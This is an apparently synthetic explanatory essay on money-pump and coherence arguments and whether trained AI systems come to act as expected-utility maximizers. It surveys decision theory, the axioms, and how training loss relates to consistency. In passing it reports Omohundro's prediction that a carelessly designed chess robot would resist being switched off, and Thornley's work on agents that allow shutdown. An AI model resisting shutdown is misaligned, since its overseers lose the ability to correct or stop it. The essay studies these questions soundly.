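# Which kind of optimality money-pump and coherence arguments require of trained AI systems

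## What a money pump is and how AI systems are trained

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds individually acceptable but that together leave it with a sure loss by its own preferences. Decision theorists use money pumps to argue that rational preferences must have a certain structure. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will come close to the rational agent of economics, who chooses as if maximizing the expected value of one utility function (a function that gives each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it). Writers on AI safety call inferences of this kind coherence arguments and have used them to make far-reaching predictions. For example, Omohundro (2009) predicted in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, that a carelessly designed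 chess robot would resist any attempt to switch it off.

AI developers train a system by running an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network scores well on a large set of examples. They do not build systems by looking for money pumps and removing them. Scoring well and being free of money pumps are different kinds of optimality. How far the first supports conclusions about the second depends on what "optimal" means, and the word has at least five meanings here.

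### A money pump with prices

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where the letters stand for options such as jobs or cities. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another when both are on offer. This definition makes sense for machines as well as people because it doesn't require feelings.

The agent starts with A and a dollar. A trader offers C in exchange for A and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C and one cent, and the agent accepts because it prefers B to C. Finally, the trader offers A for B and one cent. The agent prefers A to B, so it accepts and now holds A and 97 cents. After ten such rounds, the agent has paid 30 cents and holds the A it began with and 70 cents.

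This example assumes that the agent prefers each item to the next by a margin worth more than a cent, and that its preferences among the three items don't change as its money runs down. The first assumption is mild. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest recent treatment, Gustafsson (2022) assumes only that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The pump would still work at a thousandth of a cent per swap, only more slowly.

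The agent is worse off by its own standard, because it would rather have A and a dollar than A and 70 cents. The trader also didn't deceive the agent about any offer. In these arguments, an agent is *exploitable* when the structure of its preferences opens it to a money pump. The everyday sense is much broader and includes losing money to fraudsters who lie or to investors who understand the market better. Bales points out that an agent with perfectly orderly preferences can still lose in either of these ways.

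A money pump does not need a trader. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. Inconsistent exchange rates can also cause waste, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to develop the argument after Omohundro, shows in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. As long as she values apples at all, she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her. Her trades make up a *dominated strategy*, a course of action worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Had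 she traded at one steady rate, no rearrangement of the trades could have left her with more of one fruit and no less of the other, and an observer could have inferred from that rate what an orange was worth to her in apples. The constructive side of the argument is that avoiding waste requires consistent trade-offs, which can be written as numbers.

Philosophers represent the agent's situation as a *decision tree*, a diagram of the successive choices and chance events that an agent may face. The three swaps above make a tree with three choice points, each with one branch for "accept" and one for "refuse". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole tree in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrational preferences. An agent that looks ahead can escape the simple three-swap version, so he constructs other trees designed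 to exploit such an agent. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality must show that an otherwise rational agent that violates the requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free.

### Four axioms and a theorem

Most choices involve chance, so the standard axioms concern preferences over *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. A sure thing is a lottery with only one possible outcome.

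- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it keeps that preference when the same chance of some third lottery replaces part of each.

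The agent with cyclic preferences violates transitivity. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of Z, however small, violates continuity. Under independence, an agent that prefers an apple to a pear should also prefer "heads an apple, tails a plum" to "heads a pear, tails a plum", because the plum is the same in both. Completeness permits indifference but rules out a *preferential gap*, which is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them gets slightly better.

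A *representation theorem* is a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be written as numbers. The classical one is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for a finite list of outcomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Let lottery $L$ give these outcomes the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and let lottery $M$ give them the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, then there is a utility function $u$, the same one for every pair of lotteries, such that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$ exactly when

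$$p_1u(x_1)+\dots+p_nu(x_n)\;\geq\;q_1u(x_1)+\dots+q_nu(x_n).$$

Each side is an expected utility: the utility of every outcome, weighted by its probability, added up.

Suppose instead that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. We can assign it utilities by setting $u(A)=1$ and $u(C)=0$, then finding the gamble between A and C that the agent considers exactly as good as B for certain. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of A, then $u(B)=0.7$. Continuity together with the other axioms guarantees that such a gamble exists, and independence lets us substitute it for B inside any larger lottery. We can then use these utilities to predict other choices. For example, the agent will choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C, because 0.7 is more than the gamble's expected utility of 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, like that of a thermometer, so multiplying every utility by the same positive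 number or adding the same constant to each changes no choice. The agent with cyclic preferences can't be assigned utilities this way, because they would have to satisfy $u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$, which is impossible.

The theorem concerns what the agent chooses and does not imply that the agent stores a table of utilities. Bales adopts this weaker, "as if" reading for AI systems because it suffices for predicting them. The theorem also does not involve trades or losses, as Elliott Thornley observes in *There are no coherence theorems*. It derives a utility function from axioms, and money-pump arguments are meant to show that an agent will satisfy those axioms.

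### The premises of the coherence argument

An agent is *coherent* if it chooses as if maximizing the expected value of one utility function over outcomes. In his talk Omohundro put the argument in a few sentences: an agent must behave as an expected-utility maximizer or else be open to exploitation, by which he meant losing resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". Yudkowsky argued in a series of essays that this was one member of a large family of results, all pointing toward utilities and probabilities. Bales, crediting both men, set the argument out in separate premises so as to test each one. With the steps between them filled in, it runs:

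1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, someone could offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently capable AI systems will satisfy the four axioms.
4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility.
5. So sufficiently capable AI systems will choose as if maximizing expected utility.

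Line 4 is the representation theorem, and nobody disputes it. Line 1 depends on a separate money pump for each axiom, and these money pumps rely on further assumptions, some of which Thornley thinks are likely false. Line 2 is a prediction about machines. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a typical defence of it, arguing that strong and general enough optimization should remove any wasteful behaviour for which a better alternative takes little computation to find.

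Bales also assumes that knowing the conclusion would help predict what an AI system will do, though the logic does not strictly require this premise. Whether it would help depends partly on what counts as an outcome. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that if a utility function may rank entire histories, including every move the agent makes, then any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some function ranks exactly that history above every other. The agent that paid 30 cents to go round in circles may have preferred doing so. Restricting outcomes to states of the world that result from choices excludes this explanation, so the conclusion rules out some behaviour.

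### What training optimizes

Large language models begin as predictors of text. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network returns a probability for each token that could come next. Each prediction is scored by its *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training changes the network's internal numbers step by step to lower the average loss.

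Suppose that after a certain phrase human writers go on with "rain" 70% of the time and with "snow" otherwise. A network that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 there. One that hedges at 0.5 averages 0.69, and an overconfident one at 0.9 averages 0.76. Nothing does better than 0.61, because the writers themselves vary. Levine gives the general fact. If $r$ is the true distribution of human writing and $s$ is the distribution that the model assigns to texts, then

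$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}\left[-\log s(x)\right]=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s)+H(r).$$

$H(r)$ is the entropy of human writing, the unpredictability that no model can remove. Training can reduce only the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when the two agree. Training also works from an estimate, because developers have a finite collection of texts and no access to $r$ itself.

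After this stage, the network continues texts. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and they improve its mathematics and programming with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, for example by writing a proof or a program, and a reward function returns a number, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training makes the kinds of actions that earned reward more likely. The term *training loss* can cover both prediction and reinforcement learning. It is the number that training reduces, either prediction error or shortfall of reward, averaged over training situations. A system that passes the tests on 80% of its programming tasks has an average shortfall of 0.2. Levine warns against assuming that such a system adopts the reward function as its own utility function.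 Often it does not, especially when it is used in situations that differ from training.

The average depends on which situations go into it and how often. The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which situations occur during training. *Deployment situations* are the ones the system meets in use, whether or not similar ones occurred in training. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities. Its developers train it on a collection of worked proofs in which boundary cases, such as a zero in a denominator, hardly ever occur. They then test it on problems withheld from training. It passes because those problems, though new to the tool, come from much the same distribution as the training proofs and reuse their forms and substitutions. When a mathematician later gives it a boundary case, it fails.

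### Five things "optimal" could mean

A claim that training yields optimal systems could be any of the following.

1. *Low loss on the training data.* The system does well, on average, on the very examples that shaped it. Memorizing them would be enough.
2. *Low expected loss on the training distribution.* The system does well, on average, on fresh situations that arise with the same probabilities. Withheld test problems estimate this.
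3. *Low regret over a family of tasks.* Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy on a task, a policy being a rule for choosing actions in the light of what the agent has observed. If the best policy would earn 90 points and the agent earns 85, its regret is 5. Where a limit on regret holds for every task in the family, a rare task counts as much as a common one.
4. *No exploitable behaviour in the situations the system will meet.* No series of choices that the system actually faces in use leads it through a money pump.
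5. *No exploitable behaviour in any decision tree built from its options.* Nobody could arrange the things it chooses among into a money pump, however contrived the arrangement.

Loss and regret measure a system against an external standard, such as the token a human writer produced, the reward a developer defined, or the score of the best policy. Exploitability is measured only against the agent's own preferences, whatever anyone else thinks of them. An agent that consistently preferred worse exam answers to better ones, and always chose the worst, would have very high regret by the examiner's marks but could not be money-pumped.

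*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a procedure whose present valuation of some payoff differs from the valuation it expects to hold after updating. A bettor can sell it a sequence of contracts that together guarantee it a loss, even though each is fair by the procedure's own valuation at the time of sale. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the two predictive distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Under the paper's betting rules, the greatest sure loss is a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of the procedure's starting wealth, so a distance of 0.25 allows a guaranteed loss of up to a fifth of that wealth. The paper adds that this does not show either distribution to be empirically inaccurate. The loss comes from the disagreement between the two valuations, regardless of which is closer to the truth.

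An agent can be unexploitable in the situations it actually encounters or in every possible situation. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences only ever has to choose between A and B or between B and C. It will never pay to go round the full cycle, because nobody offers it C for A, but it would still lose money in a possible decision tree that included that offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson holds that such a tree is enough for the argument, however unlikely it is, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on what it happens to encounter. Omohundro was predicting how machines would behave, so he needed a reason for them to guard against situations that nobody has created. He noted that markets and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system redesigning itself would consider "all possible vulnerabilities"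 and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Bales more modestly suggests that AI systems may behave as expected-utility maximizers only in the situations they are most likely to encounter. He observes that developers now optimize systems in a training environment, so the resemblance might be expected to hold in similar environments.

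## What the money-pump proofs assume about an agent

A money-pump proof starts from an agent whose preferences violate an axiom and describes a decision tree in which that agent takes a sure loss. To derive the loss, the prover must specify what the agent would do at every choice point in the tree, including points it never reaches. Different violations require different trees, so the axiom follows only if the agent avoids sure losses in every tree of the relevant kind.

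### A pump for agents that look ahead

The agent with cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) loses money in the three-swap pump because it treats each swap as the last. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises the natural objection that the agent could look at the whole decision tree first. Suppose the agent also prefers A⁻ (A less one cent) to B, and C to A⁻. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. An agent that reasons backward from the end sees that it would trade B for A⁻, so accepting the second swap would leave it with A⁻, while refusing would leave it with C, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and keeps C without paying anything.

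In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson responds with a tree he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The agent again starts with A, but trading now ends as soon as it accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has A⁻ | Offer 2 follows | Accept, because refusing leads to B and it prefers A⁻ to B |
| 2 | It has B | Offer 3 follows | Accept, because refusing leads to C and it prefers B to C |
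| 3 | It has C | It keeps A | Accept, because it prefers C to A |

The reasoning starts at the bottom row and works up. The agent immediately pays a cent to keep A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. An observer would see a single payment and no cycle, because the agent never reaches offers 2 and 3. The loss depends entirely on what the agent would have done at those offers. If the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny, Gustafsson can lengthen the tree until the agent pays more than a million dollars.

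The entries in the last column depend on several assumptions. The agent knows all the offers in advance, and its preferences stay the same throughout. What it should choose at any point depends only on what it can still reach, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. The agent also trusts itself to choose rationally later on. This trust would be odd at a point the agent could reach only by choosing irrationally, and the Upfront Money Pump avoids relying on it there. Suppose the agent could reach offer 3 without choosing irrationally. It would then accept C. A rational agent would have foreseen this and taken B at offer 2, so refusing offer 2 was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, applied one step earlier, shows that refusing offer 1 is irrational.

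Without separability the loss disappears. A *resolute* agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even where this means choosing against its preferences at a later point. An agent with cyclic preferences has no best plan, since it prefers something else to each option. Gustafsson considers a rule for such cases, which excludes an option only if some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. This rule excludes A⁻, because the agent prefers A to A⁻ and also to B, the only option that A⁻ beats. A resolute agent following the rule therefore never ends up with A⁻. Working both trees through for four ways of choosing gives these results:

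| How the agent with cyclic preferences chooses | Three-swap pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each choice as its last | Ends with A⁻ | Ends with C |
| Makes a new plan at every step | Can end with A⁻ | Ends with B or C |
| Reasons backward from the end | Ends with C | Ends with A⁻ |
| Carries out the plan it made at the start | Ends with A, B or C | Ends with A, B or C |

A⁻ is the only outcome that is a sure loss. A decision tree that leads one kind of agent to A⁻ does not lead another kind there, so an exploiter needs to know how the agent chooses as well as what it prefers.

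*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, one who sticks to its plans, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness because rationality governs actions one at a time. Gustafsson also rejects resoluteness as a way to escape the money pump. Both arguments concern what rationality requires, but predicting a machine's behavior depends on whether it will stick to its plans, which it could do even if rationality does not require it.

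### What happens when a tree is missing

The proofs have the form

$$\text{for every violation } v \text{ there is a tree } T_v \text{ in which an agent with } v \text{ takes a sure loss.}$$

Avoiding a sure loss in the tree $T_v$ rules out only the violation $v$, so to conclude that an agent has no violations, we need to know that it avoids sure losses in all of these trees.

Suppose we remove offer 3 from the Upfront Money Pump. Refusing offer 2 now leaves the agent with A, which it prefers to B, so it would refuse. Offer 1 is then a choice between A⁻ and A, so the agent refuses that too and pays nothing. Its preferences are still cyclic, but as long as it never has to choose between C and A, either directly or through the outcomes of later choices, it behaves among these three options exactly like an agent with utilities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

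### The pump for completeness

Completeness matters more than the other axioms because the arguments for the others assume it. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains in a footnote that the pump for completeness uses none of the other axioms. The pump for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity assumes all three. So if an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, none of these arguments works against it.

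Transitivity illustrates this dependence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. This violates transitivity without forming a cycle. A trader could let the agent choose between A and C and, if it took C, swap its C for B and then B for A, charging a penny each time. The agent would end up with A and be two pennies poorer. But its preferences don't require it to take C at the start, and if it knows these trades are coming, it can take A.

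For the completeness pump, let A be a job in Lisbon, A⁺ the same job with an extra $100 a year, and B a job in Oslo. The agent prefers A⁺ to A. It has no preference between Lisbon and Oslo, and $100 is too little to change that, so it has a preferential gap between B and each of the Lisbon jobs. The agent starts with A⁺. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A⁺ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the Lisbon job without the extra $100 a year it could have kept.

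Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes pumps that force a loss on an agent from pumps that merely permit one. The Upfront Money Pump forces the agent to pay if it reasons backward. The Lisbon and Oslo pump only permits a loss, because the agent could refuse either swap without going against any of its preferences. However, if the agent considers each offer by itself and has no preference either way, it has no reason to object, so a trader can push it in whichever direction completes the pump.

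Thornley proposes that an agent that considers more than the current offer should follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A⁺ when it accepted B, so it now refuses A, which is worse than A⁺. It ends up with B (Oslo), which it does not consider worse than A⁺.

An agent needs memory to follow this rule, because without a record that A⁺ was once available, it has no reason to refuse A. A language model would be in this position if the earlier offers had dropped out of its input and it had no other record of them.

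The agent also needs foresight, because the rule could otherwise leave it with no permitted option. Suppose it turns down X and then finds that the only options left are Y and Z, both worse than X. Thornley assumes that the agent knows what offers are coming, reasons backward, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent avoids this situation by giving up X only if at least one later option, say Z, is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. Taking Z would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But it would then prefer X to Z by transitivity, which contradicts the assumption that Z is not worse than X. The rule therefore never makes the agent act against a preference.

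Petersen turns this idea into a formal rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent discards every available plan that it likes less than another, along with any plan that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. It then removes any remaining plan that it considered worse than an acceptable alternative at an earlier point. In the example, an agent that holds the Oslo job can keep B or take A. It prefers neither to the other, so both remain after the first step. The second step removes A because the agent considered it worse than A⁺ earlier.

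Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if no decision tree forces or even permits it to accept a sure loss. The theorems replace transitivity with the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. When the agent knows the consequences of its choices for certain, Dynamic Strong Maximality makes it invulnerable, whether it makes a new plan at every step or reasons backward. With chance events, reasoning backward still makes it invulnerable, and so does making a new plan at every step if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The memory clause is necessary, since Petersen also proves that backward reasoning without it can lead to a dominated strategy. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen adds that the results don't depend on the size or complexity of the tree.

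John Wentworth, who had argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, objected in the same discussion that the preferential gap disappears in practice, because an agent that has settled on a plan behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. This matters to Wentworth because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build agents that let people shut them down, and that depends on how the agents behave.

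Petersen replied that one run doesn't reveal an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent choosing among A, A⁺ and B sometimes takes A⁺ and sometimes B, but never A. An observer could model it as indifferent between A⁺ and B. If the agent then chooses among A⁺, B and B⁺, where B⁺ is a slightly better version of B, the observer's model predicts that it will always take B⁺, because B⁺ is better than B and B is exactly as good as A⁺. But an agent with a preferential gap will sometimes take A⁺. No single utility function fits its behaviour in both cases, but an observer can discover this only by comparing the two.

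The agent may also not know the structure of its decision tree, so that options it never considered turn up later. Here Petersen proves limits on how far the agent's behaviour can drift toward completeness. It doesn't drift if no new options appear, and if they do, the drift never exceeds a fixed limit set by the number of options that the agent cannot compare with each other.

### Whether any theorem connects incoherence to loss

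In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denies that any theorem states that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Writers on AI safety have often said that such theorems exist. Among the usual candidates, he says, the von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems start from axioms and do not involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but the losses come from betting at odds that violate probability theory, so these arguments constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief.

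Under the complete class theorem, a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Even for those agents, the step from "undominated" to "maximizes expected utility" needs a further assumption about the available options. Suppose a bet on a coin costs $1 and pays $3 for a correct call. The agent can call heads, call tails, or pass. Neither call dominates passing, because each loses a dollar if the coin lands the other way. Yet passing never maximizes expected winnings, because whatever probability the agent assigns to heads, at least one of the calls has an expected gain of 50 cents or more. Passing becomes dominated only if the agent can also choose its call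 at random, since calling heads or tails with equal probability gives an expected gain of 50 cents however the coin lands.

Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that nobody had meant "coherence theorem" in Thornley's sense. One preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, which covers any result of the form "an agent that avoids this kind of self-defeating behaviour has that kind of consistency". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* is similarly loose. It suggests that an agent must be pursuing dominated strategies if its behaviour fits no consistent overall ranking, and qualifies this summary of the theorems with "broadly speaking".

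Coherence theorems do exist on the looser definition, and a small one goes as follows. For every pair of situations $x$ and $y$, let $P(x,y)$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from $x$ to $y$, with a negative number meaning that it would demand payment. Suppose there is no round trip for which it would pay a positive total. Then if $P(x,y)>0$ and $P(y,z)>0$, $P(z,x)$ must be negative, because otherwise the agent would pay a positive total to go from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$. This short proof derives orderly preferences from the absence of money pumps, but it assumes that the agent has a price for every pair of situations, which amounts to assuming completeness.

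Thornley answers that people may use the term as they like, but that the coherence argument fails under any definition, because the theorem it relies on is either false or too weak to support the conclusion. The two sides hardly disagree about the mathematics. For a trained system, the important question is where completeness would come from, and none of the theorems on Thornley's list provides it.

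Bales is less worried about completeness. He wants to model how an AI system will behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether it will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. In a footnote, Bales says he suspects that the completeness pump succeeds for his purpose, but he doesn't argue for this. It has some support, since an agent that follows the memory rule through a single tree behaves as some agent with complete preferences would. But Petersen's example counts against it, because a model should predict choices that nobody has observed yet, and the model with complete preferences predicts those choices wrongly in his example.

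### Why continuity has no money pump

Gustafsson finds money pumps for three of the axioms, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. Bales illustrates this with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and that prefers B for certain to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A⁻ be A less a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. It must then prefer A⁻ to all of those gambles. If it holds a gamble with a 10% chance of C and a 90% chance of A, it will pay a penny to have A for certain. It will pay the same penny to remove a 1% chance of C, a 0.1% chance, or any smaller chance.

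Bales calls this *quasi-exploitation*. The agent's behaviour looks strange, but it isn't taking a sure loss, because the gamble could have ended in C and the agent has paid to remove that possibility. In a money pump, by contrast, the agent gets nothing for its money. The payment doesn't have to be certain. For agents that care only about whole units of money, Gustafsson replaces the sure payment with a chance of having to pay. This still counts against the agent, because it accepts a chance of loss with no chance of gain.

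An agent that violates continuity is nevertheless incoherent. Let $u(A)=1$, $u(B)=0.999$ and $u(C)=0$. A gamble that gives A with probability 99.99% and otherwise C has an expected utility of 0.9999, so an expected-utility maximizer would take it over B, but this agent would not. Any other value of $u(B)$ below 1 leads to the same problem. An agent could therefore satisfy the other three axioms, escape every known money pump, and still have no utility function. Bales doubts that advanced AI systems would necessarily avoid quasi-exploitation, so proponents of the coherence argument can't simply substitute it for exploitation.

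### A coherence theorem without trades

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) proves a result without traders, bets or payments. A system moves from state to state in steps until a final time $T$. The current state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. The agent values only the state at time $T$. A policy is optimal for a given set of values for the final states if, from every state, it leads to the most valuable final state the agent can still reach.

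Let $V(s,T)$ be the value of ending in state $s$. The best value still achievable from state $s$ at an earlier time $t$ is

$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'}V(s',t+1),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one step. Now suppose that there are two states from which the agent could move to either A or B. From one of them the policy moves to A, and from the other, at the same time step, it moves to B. If the policy is optimal, the first move implies that A is worth at least as much as B, and the second implies the reverse. A and B must then be worth the same, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. A series of such inconsistencies can link all the final states together. In that case the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, which would make every other policy optimal too. According to the theorem, the policies with inconsistencies linking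 all the final states are exactly those that can't be optimal for any other values.

Suppose a robot can move between any two of three rooms at every step but always stays where it is. It stays in the kitchen when it could go to the study, so the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the study. It also stays in the study when it could go to the kitchen, so the study must be worth at least as much as the kitchen. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so all three must have equal value, and there is no room the robot could be trying to reach.

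Non-dominance here means optimality from every state, judged by a single set of values for the final states. This requires much more than avoiding waste on the path the agent actually takes. If the robot always starts in the kitchen, its behaviour is consistent with valuing the kitchen most. The inconsistency appears only when we also consider what it would do in the study. The theorem involves no trader, but it still depends on choices in situations that may never arise, because it covers every state at every time, much as the money-pump proofs cover every decision tree.

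An agent also needs little consistency to satisfy the theorem's condition. If we add a cellar that the robot always leaves and never enters, and it still stays put in the other three rooms, its policy is now optimal for an agent that values the cellar at 0 and every other room at 1. The theorem also assigns a number to each final state, so it assumes that the agent can compare them all.

Wentworth and Lorell expect the result to extend to policies that are only approximately optimal. If a policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value, it could be inconsistent between A and B only if their values differ by at most about $\epsilon$. With an $\epsilon$ of 5 points, the robot could be inconsistent between rooms worth 90 and 94, but not between rooms worth 90 and 60. This works only if the limit holds from every starting state. If we know only that the robot falls short by 0.3 points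 on average, it might do perfectly from 99 of 100 starting states and lose 30 points from the remaining one.

The proof assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, because otherwise values don't attach to states in the way the proof requires. It also assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the state itself, so the theorem doesn't cover agents that choose by recalling what they turned down.

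### Preferences over outcomes and over histories

One reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* objected that it already assumes an agent that assigns utilities to outcomes and tries to maximize them, and asked why a superintelligent system should be of that kind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had pressed a related point about coherence arguments in general, which is that every policy maximizes some utility function over whole histories. To construct one, take any policy and count the number of steps for which an agent follows it before first doing something else:

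$$U(\text{history})=\text{number of steps before the first departure from the policy}.$$

An agent that always follows a given policy gets the highest possible score under a utility function that counts how often the agent takes the action the policy prescribes. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes the utility function that counts its prescribed twitches.

Wentworth and Lorell accept the mathematics. They observe that if an agent could receive any rewards before the final step, every policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards, so they set the rewards before the final step to zero. In their view, coherence is always about utility over some specified class of things, such as the state of the world at a later time, and the claim that any system maximizes something leaves this out. They also acknowledge that Shah knew the claim was misleading by itself and was using it to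 argue that we can't infer from a system's intelligence alone that it has goals, and that we also need to know facts about how people build such systems.

Gustafsson runs into the same problem in decision theory. The agent in the Upfront Money Pump could escape by distinguishing A⁻ from "A⁻ when I could have kept A" and disliking only the second. If agents could draw any distinctions they liked, every sequence of choices would count as rational. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that it can't be in this case. This limits the distinctions a rational agent can draw, but a trained system might draw irrational ones. Whether its preferences are about outcomes depends on how it was built, including whether its training rewarded results.

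### What a proof can establish about a trained system

None of the premises in these proofs concerns how an agent acquired its preferences, so the proofs apply to a trained network only once someone has established that it meets those premises. Suppose testers find that a system consistently chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Using Gustafsson's proof, they can construct a decision tree in which it would pay for something it could have kept for free. They must also check that the system reasons backward, understands the full set of offers, and has the same preferences whether the offers come in sequence or separately. If any of these conditions fails, the system may avoid paying in that tree, though a different tree might still exploit it.

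Arguing in the other direction, from the absence of losses to coherence, is harder. A system might rank a hundred options in order, except that it chooses the hundredth over the first. Testers who checked every other pair would find 4,949 choices consistent with a single utility function, yet the system's preferences would be cyclic. With enough time they could check all 4,950 pairs, but they could not test independence and continuity exhaustively, because these axioms concern lotteries, and even three outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries.

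## What a low training loss guarantees about choices

Since testing can't cover every choice a system might face, anyone who expects its choices to be consistent needs a reason to think training made them so. A low training loss is a good reason only if the behaviour that scores best is consistent. In text prediction it sometimes isn't, because a network scores best by reproducing the choices of many different people.

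### Predicting people who disagree

Suppose a network predicts how people answer multiple-choice questions. Let $d(q)$ be how often question $q$ occurs in training, $r(a|q)$ the share of people who give answer $a$, and $s(a|q)$ the probability the network gives that answer. Its average log loss is

$$\ell(s)=-\sum_q d(q)\sum_a r(a|q)\log s(a|q).$$

To find the $s$ with the lowest loss, subtract the loss of a network that gives the true probabilities:

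$$\ell(s)-\ell(r)=\sum_q d(q)\sum_a r(a|q)\left[-\log\frac{s(a|q)}{r(a|q)}\right].$$

The logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus one, so the bracket is at least $1-s(a|q)/r(a|q)$. Multiplying by $r(a|q)$ and summing over the answers gives at least $1-1=0$. So no network has a lower loss than one that gives the true probabilities, and any other network has a higher loss, because the logarithm equals its upper bound only when $s$ equals $r$.

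The loss has a separate term for each question. No term compares answers to different questions, so an inconsistency between answers does not in itself raise the loss. A real network uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question can change its answers to others. But the lowest possible loss still requires the true probabilities for every question in the data, whatever pattern they form.

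A trained system's choices can form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank three cities in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. The training data compare each pair of cities equally often.

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A (two thirds) | B (two thirds) | C (two thirds) |

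Everyone here has an orderly ranking, yet the majorities go round in a circle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. The perfect predictor gives each majority answer a probability of 2/3. Its loss per question is

$$-\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23-\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13\approx 0.637\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms.

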